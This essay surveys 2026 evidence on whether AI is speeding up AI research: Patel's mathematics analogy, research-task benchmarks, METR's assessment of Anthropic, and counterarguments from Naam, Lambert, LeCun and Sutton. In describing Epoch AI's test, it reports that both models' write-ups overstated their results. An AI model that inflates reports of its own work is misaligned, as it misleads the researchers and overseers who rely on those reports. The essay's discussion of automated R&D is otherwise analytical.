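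A tenfold increase is close to the informal estimate of Anthropic's staff, about twelvefold. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Both figures are uncertain, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up and Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and the same calculation then gives only about a threefold increase, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

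### Why AI research might resemble mathematics

AI companies' use of their own models has grown quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel also writes that the OpenAI researchers in the top tenth by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

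The spending figure is weak evidence by itself, since a researcher can spend $7,000 a day on experiments that lead nowhere. The 46% success rate is better evidence, though a person still had to step in more often than not, even on half-day tasks.

Patel argues that AI research suits the strengths of current models, which in mathematics combine great persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields. Toby Ord objects that the models prove things without asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding more than a long list of solved problems, whereas an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains better models and doesn't much mind whether anyone understands why it works.

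His example is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text. An AI system that had read all the research and could work without rest might have invented it sooner.

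One weakness of the analogy is that pretraining methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, while a new pretraining method may look good on a small model and fail on a large one months later. Pretraining research also runs short of chips in a way that mathematics doesn't. Patel and Han found that much of the past progress came from better data, and searching for better data can require training a new model on each candidate dataset. So an avalanche in pretraining would probably be slower than the one in mathematics, even if AI were equally good at coming up with ideas in both fields.

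### Tests of AI as a researcher

Several groups tested AI systems on research tasks in 2026. The results look contradictory at first, but the tasks were quite different.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that a model could not score higher just by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

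This result matters to the feedback argument because, if experiments are the constraint, an AI that learns the same amount from less than half the computing power eases that constraint. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have caught up with the best human attempts around June 2026. Still, there were only eight tasks, and the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited may not have been as good as the top researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, who have years of experience with their own systems.

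Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Each model was scored on the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

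Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty is getting the idea to work, as well as coming up with it.

Claude Fable 5 came out in June, when models would match the best experts at choosing experiments if the *TasteVal* trend held, yet it achieved almost nothing in Epoch AI's test. Choosing the next experiment in a project that someone else has set up seems to be a different skill from inventing a method. But Epoch AI tested only one method, which may have been unusually hard for a model. A repeat with several methods would be more convincing, if researchers can find enough that the newest models have never read about.

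Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and reviewers can be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the agents could carry out a project but not produce research that specialists would accept, which matches the rest of the evidence.

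Epoch AI's test is the most relevant to Pachocki's forecast, because an avalanche of pretraining advances would consist of new training methods. A score of 15% is far from that level. But that score is for a model from July, and GPT-6.2 Astra's base model is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In mathematics, models went from barely contributing to solving famous problems in less than a year. Nobody can tell from one test whether models will improve as quickly at developing training methods.

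### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The other way to answer the question is to check whether a company that already uses AI heavily is moving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team examined about 15 interviews, staff surveys, headcount, training compute and performance data that included unreleased models.

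METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement is that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement has a wider range, from about 1.3 to 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

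Together, the two central estimates mean that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and that AI adds another 0.8 times the old pace.

The result surprised even close observers. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed a lower, early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that they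 posed little catastrophic risk.

Critics have focused on the trend lines. The factor ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations of this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

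The conclusion also depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. But he considers this reading untenable once unreleased models are included, because they keep scoring above the old line. This matters for the feedback argument because faster research would produce a lasting increase in slope, while a single jump could come from one unusually large or successful training run.

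Anthropic redacted METR's strongest evidence to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. METR warns that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

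METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it had better access than any other outside group. Its finding is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research by a meaningful amount. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, and the evidence is about Anthropic. OpenAI's scores on the public index showed no comparable acceleration in 2026. However, the index leaves out OpenAI's unreleased models, and including unreleased models made a large difference for Anthropic.

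### Naam and the difficulty of building better minds

Ramez Naam has long doubted runaway self-improvement, and in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) he used the chip industry as an example. Tens of thousands of people at Intel used a huge number of computers to design better computers, which then helped design the next generation. Chips kept improving at a steady rate, even though this is the kind of feedback loop that is supposed to cause runaway improvement.

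In a follow-up essay, Naam argued that the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose the work needed to build a mind rises with the square of its ability. A mind twice as able works twice as fast, but doubling its ability again takes four times as much work as the last doubling. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, an extreme version of the last row of the table above.

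His argument is strong because he grants that the loop exists and now has data from inside an AI company. If AI had been rapidly compounding its own progress at OpenAI, the length of the tasks that agents could reliably complete would probably have risen sharply between June and October, but it didn't.

The best reply is that in his example, Intel's computers did calculations while human engineers made the decisions, and the number of engineers grew only as fast as Intel could hire. If AI takes over the decisions too, each better model adds researchers as well as improving their tools. That could change the result, because more of the inputs to research would then grow with its output. The supply of chips for experiments would still not grow this way, however, and Naam's point about difficulty applies however many researchers there are. METR's finding suggests that the difficulty had not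 yet offset the help from AI at Anthropic by October 2026, though one year of data can't show whether it will.

### Lambert on faster engineering

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, distinguishes faster engineering from building different kinds of models. AI agents can write code, start training runs and track down bugs in a fraction of the usual time, but the company may still end up with the same kind of model it would have built anyway, only earlier. A self-improving system in the strong sense would have to change what the models are, and faster engineering doesn't show that AI can do that.

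The tests above fit his distinction well. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues managed the engineering but failed at the research. GPT-5.6 Sol had plenty of experiments but found only 15% of the improvement that people had found. METR's main estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where good engineering matters most.

The distinction may matter less than it appears to. The team behind GPT-4.5 expected pretraining to improve through many small gains, and engineers who work faster can find and combine more of them. A company that makes 20 such gains in a year ends up with a very different model, even if none of them involved a new idea. That would fulfill a forecast of faster progress, but it might not fulfill Pachocki's, since he wrote of "fundamental" advances.

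Anthropic has evidence that could help settle the matter. According to Kahn, the company did not let METR publish its internal assessment of how much progress it was making on fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs, as opposed to better training methods, which is nearly the same distinction that Lambert draws. Anthropic also kept METR from comparing how much computing power it gives to capabilities research and to safety research.

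### Researchers who think language models are a dead end

Some well-known researchers doubt that better language models will lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to accumulate mistakes. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He also said that they have no goal in the outside world and do not keep learning once they are in use.

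If LeCun and Sutton are right, a lower pretraining loss is progress towards the wrong target. A model could predict OpenAI's code almost perfectly and still be unable to learn a new job the way a new employee does. Their view could also explain why AI has achieved remarkable results in mathematics but much slower gains in office work, where people rely heavily on experience that nobody has written down.

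Part of the criticism is out of date. LeCun's point about accumulating mistakes assumes that a model can't go back and correct them, but reasoning models do this constantly. Reinforcement learning also lets models learn from the results of their own attempts, which is close to what Sutton asks for, although it happens during training and on tasks that people have chosen. Sutton's complaint about continued learning still stands, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 while playing them, but lost what it had learned afterwards.

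LeCun and Sutton are mainly arguing about what it takes to build a general intelligence, and Pachocki's avalanche requires much less than that. Pretraining research happens entirely on computers, has a numerical score, and leaves a written record of nearly everything people have tried. A language model with little knowledge of the physical world and no memory of past projects could still find a better way to train its successor. It might even find the different kind of system that critics of language models are looking for.
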